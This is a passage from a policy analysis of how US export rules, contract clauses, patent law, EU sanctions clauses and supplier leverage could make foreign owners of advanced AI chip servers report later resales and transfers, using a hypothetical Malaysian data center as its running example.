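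Published evidence on whether buyers follow license conditions is old and discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Commerce's checks on exported goods in *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (2004). From fiscal year 2000 to 2002, Commerce completed checks on 428 of the 7,680 licenses it had approved for countries of concern, or about 6 percent. Officials often did not check compliance with the license conditions during these visits, and some end users may not have known what the conditions were.

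That last finding suggests that BIS should make written acknowledgment standard for any reporting condition and get a copy. No comparable figures are public for AI chip licenses. BIS keeps information about applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the under secretary who runs the agency approves its release, so outsiders usually can't see the conditions or count breaches.

### Does the license bind the next owner?

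Suppose the Malaysian company sells the licensed servers in 2028 to a company in Japan, which needs no license to receive them. The condition still requires the Malaysian company to report the sale. The Japanese company was not a party to the license, never saw it and made no statement to BIS. Parts 748 and 750 contain no general provision that attaches a license condition to the goods, so the Japanese company probably has no duty to report when it resells the servers.

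In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Commerce could impose civil penalties for export control violations without proving that the violator knew it was breaking the law. The decision concerned an earlier export control statute. It would still help BIS against an owner who overlooked a duty in the regulations, but much less against one whose supposed duty appeared only in someone else's license.

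The Japanese company would itself violate General Prohibition Ten if it bought the servers knowing that the seller was breaking its license. Attaching a copy of the condition to the sale documents would make it much harder for the buyer to say it hadn't known. BIS could go further and allow the Malaysian company to resell only to buyers who accept the same reporting duty in writing. If the Malaysian company ignored this, BIS would have a case against it, but the new owner still wouldn't have promised to report.

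License conditions can also expire. Under part 750, once goods no longer need a license, exporters and foreign consignees are generally released from any condition that would not have applied to an unlicensed shipment. If BIS dropped its license requirement for Malaysia in 2028, the company's duty to report could end even though the servers were still running in Johor. This is a real concern because the rules on AI chips have changed often. A duty written into the regulations would not depend on the license requirement.

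### The H200 rule for China

The most detailed public terms for AI chip licenses are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously presumed it would deny applications to send advanced chips to China, but since January 15, 2026, it has considered some of them case by case. To qualify, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must be exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both technical limits.

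An applicant that wants case-by-case review must supply a nine-part certification. Several parts protect American supply. One limits the total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau to half of what customers in the United States have received. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before export.

Other parts depend on facts that only the buyer has. The applicant must obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and send them to BIS with a description of the site's physical security. The applicant must also list the intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights (learned numerical values) of models trained on them to users the license did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

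The applicant submits all of this to BIS. The rule doesn't require the Chinese buyer to register with BIS or write to it directly. It also doesn't require anyone to report later changes in the chips' owner or location, although it does restrict what may happen later to model weights. BIS may have thought such reports unnecessary, since a transfer to another user in China would need its own license and BIS would presume denial. But the buyer wouldn't need that license to move the chips to another of its buildings, or to sell them to a leasing company and rent them back.

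BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. Collecting a list of remote users from a Chinese cloud company would surely take longer. If BIS also wanted serial numbers and regular updates, it would need a more realistic estimate of the burden and staff to read the submissions.

One feature of the rule makes enforcement easier. The more favorable review appears to be tied to first importing the chips into the United States and paying a 25 percent tariff, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States, where a lab can test them and an applicant must take responsibility for the license. In the Malaysian example, the servers could go from Taiwan to Johor with no American license holder.

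### The Gulf approvals and validated end users

Chip exports to the Gulf have required licenses for longer than exports to Malaysia. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. Commerce said the approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance.

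Commerce did not publish the conditions, so it is unclear whether the companies must report each transfer or only file periodic reports of what they hold. The approvals show that BIS will put reporting duties on a foreign owner when the order is big enough. But G42 and Humain are unusually easy to hold to such terms because they are large and well known, they want more chips, and their governments want good relations with Washington, with which the UAE has an AI agreement. A small Malaysian company selling its only servers has none of these reasons to cooperate.

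BIS can also obtain a continuing promise from a buyer through validated end-user status. BIS approves a trusted company in advance, and suppliers can then ship specified goods to it without a separate license each time. In return, the company accepts duties such as keeping records and letting US officials visit its sites. BIS created a version for data centers in October 2024.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided that version into two kinds in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes them as a universal status and a national status. Universal status was for companies from the United States and close allies, and let them build data centers in most of the world. National status was for companies from most other countries, and covered one country at a time. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before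 chips went to a new data center. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, the operator needed universal status too.

BIS introduced the validated data center status three months before the now-rescinded Diffusion Rule, so the status doesn't depend on that rule. It could also be more attractive now to Malaysian companies, which needed no license in the summer of 2025 and so had nothing to gain from an exemption. BIS keeps control over companies that rely on the status because it can withdraw it, as it announced in August 2025 that it would do for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China.

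According to Morrison Foerster, one part of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept is a license exception for chips that are still being manufactured or stored before delivery. Hogan Lovells says companies that use it must track how many controlled items enter and leave each facility and update their records at least every six months. This duty covers server assemblers and distributors' warehouses, where chips change hands often. But the companies keep the records themselves, so BIS has to ask for them, and the duty does not extend to the data center where the chips end up.

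### Five countries where most transfers now need a license or a report

The November 2026 rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials.

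The license requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, provided that certain reports are made. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must make these reports, so the company receiving or using the chips does not have to report the delivery.

If the Singapore distributor sells 150 servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, the distributor must report the sale. If the subsidiary later sells them to another American company's subsidiary in Malaysia, it becomes the transferor and must report that sale. A sale to a Malaysian bank would need a license instead. A seller that failed to report would presumably lose the exclusion and so have made an unlicensed transfer, which is much more serious than filing a form late.

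Under the rule, the Malaysian data center company, which has no American parent, now needs a license to buy more servers. It generally also needs one to sell its existing servers, including those it bought without a license in 2025, to another Malaysian company that will use them.

Nearly every lawful change of end user within these five countries should now lead to an application or a report. The rule still doesn't cover sale-and-leaseback deals or moves between a company's own buildings, and it doesn't help once the chips leave for a country where no license is required.

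### Thermal cameras and weapons

BIS created section 743.3 of the EAR, the thermal-camera rule behind the CNAS draft, in 2009, when it stopped requiring licenses to export certain cameras to a group of friendly countries. Exporters no longer had to wait for permission, but they had to report some of their exports. The current version requires them to report unlicensed exports of more than 100 cameras of certain types.

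This history probably explains two oddities in the CNAS draft. One is the threshold of 100 items, which makes sense for cameras but is odd for AI servers, since a single server can cost several hundred thousand dollars. The other is the word "exports", which creates so much doubt about resales abroad but fits a rule written for companies shipping cameras from the United States. Section 743.3 shows that BIS can run a reporting system for goods that need no license, but it is weak evidence that foreign resellers would take part in one, because the exporters who report under it are in the United States and received something in return.

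Arms export rules are a better model for dealing with later owners. For significant military equipment, which includes tanks, missiles and many firearms, the State Department requires the exporter, the foreign consignee and the foreign end user to sign a Nontransfer and Use Certificate (Form DSP-83). If the end user is private, the department can also require the end user's government to sign. The foreign parties promise not to resell the equipment, even within the same country, without the department's written approval.

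An owner who wants to sell must then ask for retransfer consent, naming the new user and the new use. For significant military equipment, the new user signs another DSP-83. Because each owner makes its own promise before it receives the goods, the duty doesn't have to pass automatically with a sale.

The arms rules also require some foreign sellers to report transfers. A foreign company that builds certain less sensitive American components into its own military products can supply those products to NATO governments and a few other allies without prior approval, but it must notify the State Department within 30 days of the reexport. The rules allow reporting after the transfer, much as the CNAS draft would require, only because the original license and the recipient's identity have already removed most of the risk.

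BIS could require each buyer of a controlled server to sign a short certificate with its name, the server's address and a promise to report the next transfer. The seller would send the certificate to BIS. A regulation would have to make it unlawful to transfer a server without the certificate, since a license condition alone can't bind anyone who isn't a party to the license.

The comparison with weapons has limits. Arms buyers are mostly governments and their contractors, and they need American spare parts and ammunition for decades. A server may be obsolete in five years, and a secondhand buyer may never need anything from the United States. A government that buys 40 fighter jets can sign for each of them, but data centers buy AI chips by the tens of thousands and resell them through dealers who work in days or weeks. Asking for consent for each resale would slow this market badly, while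 a certificate that takes effect as soon as the buyer signs it would cause much less delay.

### Chips that arrived without a license

The Malaysian company's servers could carry different duties depending on when it bought them. The table compares the servers it bought without a license in 2025 with identical ones bought under a license in 2027. It assumes that the 2027 license requires the company to report every change of owner or location, and that no Chinese company is involved.

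| Event after the purchase | Servers bought in 2025 | Servers bought in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the company's other building | No report | Report |
| Sale to a Kuala Lumpur fund that leases them back | No report | Report |
| Sale to a Malaysian company that will use them | New license | New license, and a report |
| Sale to an American company's Malaysian subsidiary | Report, to use the exclusion | Report |
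| Sale and shipment to Japan | No license or report | Report |

Before November 2026, the 2025 servers would have been outside the licensing system at nearly every step. They now enter it if the company sells them to a local user, and BIS can then set conditions for the new owner. If the company keeps them or sends them to Japan, BIS may never learn where they are.

BIS came close to having a record of this purchase. Under the Diffusion Rule, small buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license, according to Hogan Lovells. If the company's servers held H100s, its 1,200 chips would have totaled about 19 million TPP, which is under that limit. The company would still have had to certify that it would not pass the chips to prohibited users, and the seller would have had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days. The seller would also have had to notify BIS before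 any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but BIS abandoned the rule that month.

BIS cannot fix the omission now by licensing the original sale, because Part 748 does not allow applications for shipments that have already taken place, so it has to wait until the owner needs something else from it.

### Using new licenses to find old chips

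Before approving the company's next order, BIS could require a list of all the controlled chips the company already owns, with serial numbers and addresses. The new license could then require the company to keep the list current and report transfers of both old and new chips. Leaving servers off the list would be a false statement to BIS, which is a violation even if BIS previously had no power over those servers.

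BIS probably has the authority to require information about a company's existing chips as part of a license application. Part 748 lets it demand additional information that confirms or amplifies an application, and it can require supporting documents case by case. A company's existing chips are relevant to whether it needs more and whether it can account for them. The argument is weaker for chips that an affiliate holds in another country, but few applicants would want to dispute the requirement while BIS was deciding on their order.

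BIS has asked similar questions before. The Diffusion Rule revised the notice that sellers had to file for some less powerful chips. According to Hogan Lovells, the notice had to cover approvals the end user had received in the previous 12 months and, if the chips were going into a computing cluster, the cluster's total computing power. That total could include machines bought years earlier. BIS would not have learned where each machine was, but the requirement shows that it already considered a buyer's other chips within its remit.

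The Malaysian company would have to provide any inventory, but the applicant might be its distributor. The company may not want the distributor to know how many servers it has bought elsewhere. BIS could let the company file the inventory directly, and then tell the distributor only that the filing was complete.

Missing chips are a harder problem because reporting them could reveal a possible violation. Suppose the company bought 150 servers but can find only 130 because a former manager sold the rest. To avoid disclosing this, it might apply through a new subsidiary that has none of the old servers. BIS would therefore need to ask for the holdings of every company under the same control. It would also need to encourage honest reporting. Part 764 already gives companies credit for voluntarily disclosing violations, and BIS could reduce penalties further for a few months for owners who report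 missing chips and identify the buyer.

Even a well-designed inventory would cover only the owners who want more chips. The shell company that sent 2,400 H100s to China had no reason to apply for a license and answer questions. Honest declarations from other owners would still help BIS look for companies like it. If the large data centers in Johor had declared most of the chips that distributors sold there, investigators could concentrate on the buyers who hadn't declared theirs.

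Owners who don't want more chips might still report if doing so made their chips easier to resell. The Malaysian company needs a license to sell its 2025 servers to a local buyer, and it could lose the sale while waiting for one. BIS already waives the license for sales to American companies in the same country, and it could do the same for owners who had registered their chips and reported each sale. The company would then have a reason to register servers it planned to get rid of. BIS would give up its chance to refuse a bad buyer, so it would probably have to limit the waiver to buyers it had already checked. The waiver would also give no incentive to an owner selling to Japan, who doesn't need a license.

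## Can a purchase contract oblige the next owner to report?

A purchase contract can oblige the Malaysian company to report a sale to Japan, even though that sale needs no license from BIS. The Singapore distributor could have written such a duty into the 2025 contract for the 150 servers, and a court could enforce it. But the contract would bind only the company that signed it, so the Japanese buyer would have no duty to report a later sale unless it also signed an agreement to do so.

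### What the contract could say

Some chip companies already use similar terms. Grunewald and Fist cite the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, which has said, without naming companies, that some forbid customers to resell chips and regularly audit distributors' sales. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises data center operators and their suppliers to seek audit rights, grounds for suspending or ending a contract, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks.

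The table shows how the distributor might have used six clauses in the 2025 contract.

| Clause | What the Malaysian company would promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before resale | To give the buyer's name, the new address and the serial numbers 30 days ahead | A company hiding a sale will say nothing |
| Notice after resale | To give the same details within ten days | The servers may already have disappeared |
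| Audit right | To let an inspector see the racks and the sales records | The racks are empty after a sale |
| Fixed damages | To pay a set sum for each unreported sale | A court may refuse to enforce it as a penalty |
| Buy-back right | To offer the servers to the distributor first | The distributor must find the money |
| Flow-down clause | To sell only to a buyer that accepts all these terms, including this one | The company has to get the signature |

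A notice to the distributor becomes a transfer notification only when someone passes it to a government. The contract could instead require the company to write to BIS and send the distributor a copy.

The distributor would need the fixed damages because it loses no money when a customer fails to send an email. Without an agreed sum, a court might award it almost nothing. If each server cost $300,000, damages of 10 percent of the price would come to $4.5 million for all 150.

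*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that Nvidia has the right to reclaim chips if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published these requirements, so it is unclear whether they also cover resale.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the 2025 contract had contained all six clauses, and in 2027 the Malaysian company sells the servers to a firm in Osaka. If the company follows the contract, it gives notice and has the Osaka firm sign the same terms. The Osaka firm must then report when it sells the servers in 2029.

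Normally, only the Malaysian company could sue the Osaka firm, and it has been paid and may no longer exist. The distributor can get around this by having the new contract give it the right to enforce the reporting clause as a named third party. Singapore and English statutes allow this, but Malaysia has no general equivalent, so the contract should be governed by Singapore or English law.

If the Malaysian company never asks for the signature, the Osaka firm owes no duty to report. The distributor can sue the Malaysian company for breaking its promise, but later owners are free to sell without telling anyone. Nvidia's chips might be sold four times, first to a server maker, then to the distributor, the Malaysian company and finally the Osaka firm. If each seller obtained the signature nine times in ten, only about two-thirds of servers would reach Osaka with the duty intact. Sellers with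 something to hide would be among those who left it out. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips, which is where the chain of signatures is weakest.

Printing the duty on the server would not bind the next owner. In *Taddy v. Sterious* (1904), an English tobacco company had printed a minimum resale price on its packets, with a notice that anyone accepting the goods agreed to it. A retailer bought the tobacco from a wholesaler and sold it for less. The court held that the retailer was not bound, even though the retailer knew about the notice, because such conditions do not pass to later buyers along with the goods.

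The distributor might still sue the Osaka firm for inducing a breach if the firm knew about the flow-down clause and persuaded the Malaysian company to ignore it. That risk could lead a careful buyer to ask to see the earlier contract, but it would not create a duty to report the next sale.

The distributor also cannot add these terms to the real 2025 sale unless the company agrees. Many owners may already be selling. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips had gone up for sale after the November remote access rule. Owners who bought without a reporting clause can sell without breaking any promise to their supplier.

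### Why patents do not fill the gap

A chipmaker cannot use its US patents to control the resale of chips it has sold, even though patents can be enforced against people who never signed a contract. The US Supreme Court established this limit on patent owners in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017).

Lexmark sold printer toner cartridges at about 20 percent off to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It also put a microchip in each cartridge to prevent reuse. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, got around the microchips, refilled the cartridges and sold them. These companies had signed no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement. One of them, Impression Products, took the case to the Supreme Court.

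The Court held that when a patent owner sells a product, its patent rights in that product end, whatever restrictions it puts on the sale. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts against the customers who had signed them. The Court relied on an old common-law principle against limits on the resale of goods. It gave the example of a shop that repairs and sells used cars, which could hardly operate if every maker of a car part could restrict the car's resale.

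The Court applied the same rule to cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad. The US government had proposed a compromise that would let a seller keep its US patent rights in a foreign sale by expressly reserving them. The Court rejected it, with only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissenting on this point. A chipmaker therefore cannot preserve its US patent rights by adding a sentence to its contracts with foreign buyers.

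A reporting duty interferes with resale much less than Lexmark's ban did, but the decision in that case applies regardless of how heavy the restriction is. US patents would also have little bearing on a sale from Malaysia to Japan, because they cover acts in the United States and imports into it. Nvidia would need to rely on Malaysian or Japanese patents, and each country has its own rules on which patent rights survive a sale.

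The rule is different for licenses to manufacture a product. The Court said that if a licensee knowingly sells outside the terms of its license, the patent owner can sue both the licensee and a buyer who knew of the breach. A chip designer could license a manufacturer to sell only to customers who sign a reporting clause, which would give the manufacturer a strong reason to get the first buyer's signature. But once the manufacturer sold the chip to a customer who had signed, the designer's patent rights in that chip would end, and a customer who later failed to report would only be breaking a contract. The method also has little use where Nvidia sells finished chips to server makers, because that sale already ends its patent rights.

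Rantanen noted on the patent law blog Patently-O that the decision left open how patents apply to licenses of goods or services that fall short of a sale. For chips, software licenses are the more practical example. Nvidia licenses the drivers that run its processors, and in 2017 it changed the license for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid most use of the drivers in data centers. A new owner who accepts a software license makes its own agreement with Nvidia, even if it bought the hardware from someone else. Nvidia could put a reporting duty in that agreement, but an owner that never accepted the license would not have agreed to report.

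### Leasing and retained title

An American company could keep more control by leasing the servers instead of selling them. If it leased the 150 servers to the Malaysian company for five years, it would remain their owner. The Malaysian company would have no right to sell them, and even a good-faith buyer would normally have to give them back.

Leasing also puts the reporting duty on a party within reach of US courts. Under the CNAS draft, the American owner would have to report both the delivery to Malaysia and any later move to another address. The lease would have to require the Malaysian company to announce moves and allow inspections, because otherwise the owner might not learn of them. A dishonest customer could still ship the servers to China, where the owner might have little chance of recovering them.

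Retained title is a weaker form of control. The seller hands over the servers but owns them until the buyer has paid in full, perhaps two or three years later, when this control ends. Before then, the buyer may be able to pass good title to someone else. Malaysia's Sale of Goods Act protects a buyer who purchases in good faith from someone holding goods under an earlier, unfinished sale, if the new buyer does not know of the first seller's rights. American law treats retained title as only a lender's claim on the goods.

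Both arrangements make it harder for the buyer to borrow. Cloud companies often use their chips as security for loans. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips in 2023. The Malaysian company can offer its $45 million worth of servers to a bank if it owns them, but not if it leases them. If it leases, it must also pay the leasing company for the risk that the servers will lose value quickly.

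Leasing therefore suits customers who would have chosen it anyway. Making it compulsory would require American companies to finance nearly all the advanced chips used abroad.

Any reporting scheme also needs to cover banks that lend against servers. If the Malaysian company stopped repaying its loan and the bank sold the servers, the bank would be selling them without ever having accepted the distributor's terms. The distributor could require lenders to accept the flow-down clause before they take the servers as security.

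### The EU's compulsory clause

Governments can require companies to include a particular clause in their contracts. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2023) added article 12g to the EU's sanctions on Russia. Since March 20, 2024, this article has required exporters of certain goods to contractually prohibit their customers from re-exporting them to Russia or for use there.

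The rule covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", a list that includes many electronic components. It does not apply to sales to the United States, Japan and several other partner countries. According to Clifford Chance (2024), it applies to EU companies and to foreign companies whose contracts involve exports from the EU.

Each contract must contain "adequate remedies" for a breach. The European Commission's *"No Re-Export to Russia" Clause* (2024) explains that these should be strong enough to deter the buyer, and gives termination and a financial penalty as examples. The Commission later added stopping deliveries to these examples, according to Arthur Cox (2024). An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority, but article 12g does not expressly require the exporter to collect the penalty.

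The Commission also published a model clause, parts of which resemble a transfer notification duty. The buyer must monitor what later resellers do, tell the seller immediately about any problem, and answer the seller's requests for information within two weeks. The penalty is a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods, whichever is higher, and the model clause leaves the percentage blank. Kyocera, a Japanese manufacturer, published a version on its German ceramics website that still has the placeholder "[Importer/Buyer]".

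The model clause requires the buyer to use "best efforts" to stop later resellers from frustrating the ban, but not to make them sign the same clause. In April 2022, the Commission had advised, but not required, exporters to use a stronger flow-down clause that would forbid resale to anyone who would not also promise to keep the goods out of Russia.

Article 12g required exporters to add the clause even to contracts signed before December 19, 2023, if they still had deliveries to make after 2024. Some customers might refuse, and Arthur Cox says the Commission allows exporters, in exceptional cases, to send a one-sided notice of the ban instead. The notice may satisfy the exporter's duty to the EU, but it does not give the exporter a promise it can enforce. A similar US rule could change the distributor's continuing supply contracts, but it would not affect completed sales.

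There is little evidence of what the clause itself has achieved. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) found that the early bans raised trade costs by only 19 percent, partly because goods took indirect routes. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8 percent of their prewar level. The clause took effect in the same period, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

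Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, compared what possible transit countries bought from the EU with what they sold to Russia, and found only limited evidence that they were passing on EU goods. But trade statistics count categories of goods, so they cannot be used to trace an individual item. A Ukrainian presidential adviser quoted in Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions* said that at least €47 million of sanctioned goods reached Russia through Hong Kong between January 2024 and February 2025. According to Kharon, the EU has since given member states a way to intervene when they suspect that a shipment will be diverted, which suggests that European governments did not consider the clause sufficient.

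The same 2023 regulation uses a more direct method for oil tankers. EU owners must notify their national authority immediately when they sell a tanker to a buyer outside the EU, identifying the buyer and giving the ship's permanent identification number. Owners also had to report sales going back to December 5, 2022. This is close to what Grunewald and Fist propose for chips, but the EU rule binds only owners who are EU citizens, residents or companies, so the foreign buyer does not have to report when it sells the tanker again.

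BIS could go further than the EU and require a signed certificate from each new buyer, like the one for weapons. But if BIS can require that, it can probably require the seller to report directly. A contract would mainly let a private company sue in a foreign court.

### Enforcing the clause abroad

Courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so a Malaysian court would be unlikely to enforce a BIS penalty. It would, however, hear the distributor's claim that a customer had broken a contract.

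Arbitration would usually be the best way to bring that claim. Malaysia, Singapore and Japan all belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries and can refuse only on limited grounds. The United States and Malaysia have no comparable treaty on court judgments. But an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so the distributor still could not use arbitration against an Osaka firm that had signed nothing.

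The $4.5 million in fixed damages might not survive. Courts in many countries will not enforce a sum that punishes a breach, but they draw the line in different places:

- English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free parking lot, although the overstay had cost the operator nothing.
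- Singapore's highest court declined to follow that approach in *Denka Advantech v. Seraya Energy* (2020). It asks whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the likely loss when the parties signed.
- Malaysian courts award reasonable compensation up to the agreed sum, and the seller does not always have to prove its actual loss.

The distributor would therefore do better to choose English law than the law of its own country. It can argue that it has a legitimate interest in knowing where controlled chips go, but it would struggle to show that a missing report was likely to cost it $4.5 million.

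German law poses a different problem because it strictly regulates standard terms that a company uses repeatedly. Baker Tilly advises against copying the Commission's model clause into contracts under German law, partly because the clause leaves the amount of the penalty unclear and does not explain how the penalty relates to other damages. If a court struck out the clause, the contract would no longer ban re-export, and the exporter itself might have broken article 12g.

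The Malaysian company might also object that the clause makes a private contract serve American foreign policy. The European Community raised a similar objection in 1982, during the Soviet pipeline dispute. Its protest against the US embargo also condemned American encouragement of contracts in which European companies agreed to follow US export rules. That same year, a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, the subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment despite the embargo, although that case concerned a US regulation and not a promise by the buyer.

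A court is more likely to enforce a clause that requires a short factual report, with any damages paid to the seller, than one that lets BIS set a fine. Enforcement would be harder if the country's own law forbade the report.

The distributor may not want to bring a claim, because arbitration is expensive, it lost no money from the missing report, and the Malaysian company may be a customer it hopes to keep. If the company has sold its assets and closed, there may be no money left to collect.

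A deposit would solve part of this problem. The distributor could collect an extra 2 percent of the price, or $900,000, and return it when the company reported a sale to a named buyer who had signed the same terms. The company would then have a reason to report even if it was leaving the business. But courts might limit the distributor's right to keep the deposit, much as they limit penalties, and a smuggler might treat it as a cost, since the large markup on chips sold into China would easily cover it.

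### Reporting and EU competition law

If the buyer were in Germany instead of Osaka, the distributor would also have to consider EU competition law. The EU treats many limits on where or to whom a customer may resell goods as serious restrictions of competition. A general exemption covers many other supply terms, but only if the seller and the buyer each have no more than 30 percent of their markets. Grunewald and Fist estimate Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, so the exemption would not cover its terms.

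A duty to report is easier to defend than a ban on resale because the owner can still sell to anyone at any price. But reporting can help a supplier enforce a hidden ban. Under the Commission's long-standing guidelines, tracking goods by serial number can support a finding that a supplier is restricting resale if the supplier also pressures its customers. A flow-down clause carries more risk than a simple reporting duty because it forbids sales to buyers who will not sign. Article 12g avoids most of this difficulty because EU law itself requires the ban, which concerns Russia.

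The supplier could reduce the risk by having no power to approve the sale and keeping the reports from its sales staff. The CNAS draft asks for the purchase order, which would normally show the price. The Malaysian company should send that document only to BIS, because the distributor may be trying to sell new servers to the same buyer.

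## What leverage do chipmakers and distributors have over owners abroad?

A supplier can refuse a customer's next order as punishment, without going to court. If the Malaysian company sold its 150 servers without telling anyone, the distributor in Singapore might never collect damages, but it and Nvidia could both stop selling to the company. The threat can work even on an owner that never signed a reporting clause, as long as it still wants something from its suppliers.

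### From the chip designer to the owner

Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC makes them. Nvidia sells most of them to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers. These server makers sell directly to large data centers and reach smaller ones through distributors, some of which sell to resellers. In its annual reports, Nvidia calls cloud companies that buy this way "indirect customers" and can only estimate how much of its revenue comes from them.

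| Supplier | Usual customers | What it can withhold | What it knows about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Server makers, distributors and some large data centers | New chips, official partner status, paid software and support | The planned user, if it asked before the sale |
| Server maker | Distributors and large data centers | New servers, repairs, spare parts, server firmware | The delivery address, and later who asks for repairs |
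| Distributor | Resellers and smaller data centers | New servers, credit, help with warranty claims | Its own buyer's name and address |
| Reseller | Final owners | New or used servers | Its own buyer, if it keeps records |

Nvidia can put pressure on owners it doesn't sell to by telling server makers which buyers not to supply. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

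But this method relies on the server makers being honest. US prosecutors have accused a Supermicro co-founder and two others of smuggling Nvidia hardware into China. The hardware was worth $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

### What suppliers can withhold

Access to new chips is the strongest leverage chipmakers and distributors have, at least while chips are scarce. This leverage may not last. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* noted growing concern about a possible glut in 2027. Many B300s are also already up for resale, so a company that Nvidia cuts off might be able to buy from another owner.

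Repairs matter more for AI chips than for ordinary computers. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the Malaysian company's 1,200 chips would have about 110 such faults a year. A restart fixes some of these, but others require a new part, which a server maker could refuse to provide.

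Warranties can also encourage later owners to identify themselves to the manufacturer. Dell lets the seller of a used machine transfer its registration online, using the machine's serial number, so that the next owner can get support. This gives Dell a private record of some changes of ownership, but nobody has to register a sale, and the incentive to do so ends when the warranty expires.

Software is a weaker form of leverage. Nvidia charges for some software and technical support, but anyone can download its basic drivers for free, and a version that already works will keep working. Nvidia could withhold security updates until an owner reported a sale, but this would expose the computers of the owner's customers to attack. Nvidia would also need a way to recognize the chips before it could refuse to update them.

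### Which owners would report?

Chipmakers and distributors have the most leverage over companies that expect to keep buying. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a hub in Malaysia, said it would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if this helped get its customers approved for chips, even though it worried that the new checks would slow down business with honest customers (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

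An owner is less likely to hide a sale if it expects its supplier to find out and cut it off. Suppose a buyer offers the Malaysian company an extra $4 million to keep a sale quiet, and the company expects to make $9 million from its next order of servers. On financial grounds alone, it should refuse if it thinks there is more than about a 44 percent chance that Nvidia will discover the sale and cut it off. If the company is leaving the business, it would lose nothing by being cut off, even if discovery were certain.

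Suppliers have little leverage over a university that bought one cluster with a grant, or a shell company set up for a single order. A firm in Osaka that buys used servers may want repairs or technical support, but if it can get both from an independent dealer, it has little reason to answer Nvidia's questions.

Suppliers can use new chips to encourage reporting only if owners that report are more likely to get them. Cutting off a whole country can therefore make owners there less likely to report. If Nvidia will not supply anyone in Malaysia, a Malaysian company gains nothing by reporting its sales, since it can't get new chips either way.

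Owners also need to know the rules. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved customers in Asia that left out more than half of its buyers there. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* reported that Nvidia had not published its criteria for readmission, and warned that an honest operator might be excluded because of one of its shareholders. An owner in that position could reasonably doubt that an honest report would help, and might worry that naming a buyer would count against it.

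### What Nvidia has announced

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and said it now covered more than 100,000 data center chips. The software was optional at first, which limited its value against smuggling, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the time.

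Nvidia said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery and would apply the new US remote access rules worldwide. It created the post of chief compliance officer and a team to assess national security risks.

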